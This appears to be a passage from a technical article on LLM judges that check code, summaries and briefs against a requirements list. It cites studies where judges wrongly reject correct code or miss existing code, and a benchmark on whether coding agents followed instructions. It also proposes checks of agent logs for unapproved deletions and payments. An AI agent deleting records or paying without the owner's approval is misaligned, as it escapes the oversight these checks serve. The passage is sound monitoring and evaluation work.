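Models that judge code tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models often rejected correct code. Asking them to explain the verdict and propose a fix made this worse, contrary to the usual advice to have a model explain itself. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. Jin and Chen's remedy is to run the original and the proposed fix through the same tests. If a model rejects `request_day <= 30`, but the original passes the day-30 test and the "fix" fails it, the rejection was wrong.

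A judge can also report something as absent because it didn't look far enough. The main error of Yan and colleagues' judge was scoring a component zero when its code existed. The judge could inspect the project only eight times per component. Trace links would help by showing it where to look.

Binding force and side constraints are harder to judge than presence. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' verdicts on coding agents with those of human annotators in 200 cases. The verdicts agreed strongly on simple matters, such as which files an agent had read, but less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which meant tracking every action across a long log. For R6, it would be more reliable to have a program extract each deletion from the log and ask the judge only whether the owner had agreed to it.

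Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Calboreanu warns that one inspector's blind spots persist through repeated audits unless another vendor's model provides evidence. The protocol's repeat scoring can't reveal such a blind spot, because the judge will miss the same thing both times.

### What to check on every run

The cost grows with the number of requirements times the number of artifacts. With four artifacts, six requirements need 24 checks and 200 requirements need 800. Repeating the measurement ten times to estimate a noise floor takes ten times as many checks and ten runs of the pipeline. Among Fox and colleagues' methods, the single long call cost $0.046 per note. The fact-by-fact method cost about ten times as much, or about three times as much when several notes shared one list of facts. The lower ratio is probably the better guide here, because all four artifacts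 share one list of requirements.

| Check | Main cost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Search each artifact for requirement and glossary identifiers | almost nothing | every run |
| Behaviour tests, including day 30 and an unapproved 800 euros | computing time | every run |
| Extract deletions and payments from the agent's log | almost nothing | every run |
| Ask a judge about each critical requirement in the summary and the brief | a few short calls | every run |
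| Owner confirms new, replaced and withdrawn requirements | the owner's time | every change to the list |
| Score all requirements in all artifacts and list additions | hundreds of calls for a large project | periodic audit |
| Seeded errors and a hand-read sample | preparation and some calls | when the judge or its prompt changes |
| Repeated runs and the control with the original specification | many full runs | when comparing pipelines or changing the model |
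| Remove each requirement and regenerate the code | thousands of generations for 200 requirements | for disputed cases only |

Updating the list of lasting instructions is also fast enough to do on every run. Wang and colleagues' small model took between 0.03 and 13 seconds to go through the user's messages in a 100,000-token session. Their tests of GPT-5.4-mini on longer sessions, however, cost about $800, which is affordable for an occasional audit but not for each change to a refund tool.

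The judge should check the summary and the brief on every run because errors there are hard to detect later. Tests can catch a wrong limit in R2, but they won't catch a missing R6 until the agent has a record to delete. If the judge finds the omission before the coding agent starts, it's still possible to restore the missing line from the confirmed list.
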